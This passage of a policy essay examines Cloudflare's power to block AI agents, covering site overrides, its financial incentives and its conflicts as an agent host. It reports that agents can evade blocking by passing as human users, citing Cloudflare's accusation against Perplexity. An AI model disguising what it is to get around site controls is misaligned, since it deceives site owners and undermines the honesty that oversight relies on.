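An agent can evade blocking by pretending to be a person, whereas a website cannot hide from its own proxy. Cloudflare accused Perplexity of such disguise in 2025, and Amazon made the same accusation a few months later. An agent that runs in the user's own browser, with the user's IP address and login, looks much like the user. After the August ruling, computer crime law is also least likely to apply to this kind of agent. Blocking therefore works best against agents that identify themselves. Lee and Becker promised that honesty would earn a bot "more access, not less", but on a page with ads, an agent that identifies itself now gets less access by default than one that passes for a human.

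If enough agents hide what they are, sites will probably respond by checking everyone. PC Gamer's *Increasingly the distinction between bots and humans is moot* reported Cloudflare's prediction that sites may require an account before showing anything. Cloudflare would prefer methods like Privacy Pass, which let visitors prove they have passed a check without revealing who they are. Either way, whoever has the power to exclude agents would also gain power over human visitors.

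Another difference is that site owners can overrule Cloudflare's decisions about agents. When Cloudflare dropped Kiwi Farms, no other customer could bring the forum back onto the network, but a shop that likes a removed agent can let it back in the same day. This limits the damage to an agent that people value, provided the shops notice. A shop that loses a few visits from one agent may never find out, nor may the person using the agent, whereas a dropped website knew at once that it was offline and could tell its users where to go.

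Cloudflare also has a financial incentive to block agents that it did not have with websites. The Daily Stormer was a paying customer, so Cloudflare had a small financial reason to keep it, as well as a general interest in being known as a company that drops nobody. Most agents pay Cloudflare nothing, while publishers pay it to keep bots out. Too much blocking would hurt Cloudflare's business, however, since shops want agents that arrive ready to buy.

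Cloudflare sells services to people who build agents. Lee and Becker mentioned that its Developer Platform runs automated programs for thousands of operators, which makes Cloudflare an intermediary under its own definition. It therefore judges companies that compete with it for the same customers, whereas it ran no forum that competed with 8chan. There is no sign that Cloudflare has favoured its own platform, and on paper the platform must meet the same conditions for Verified status as Browserbase. Outsiders could check for favouritism more easily if the forthcoming trust bands include the agents Cloudflare hosts.
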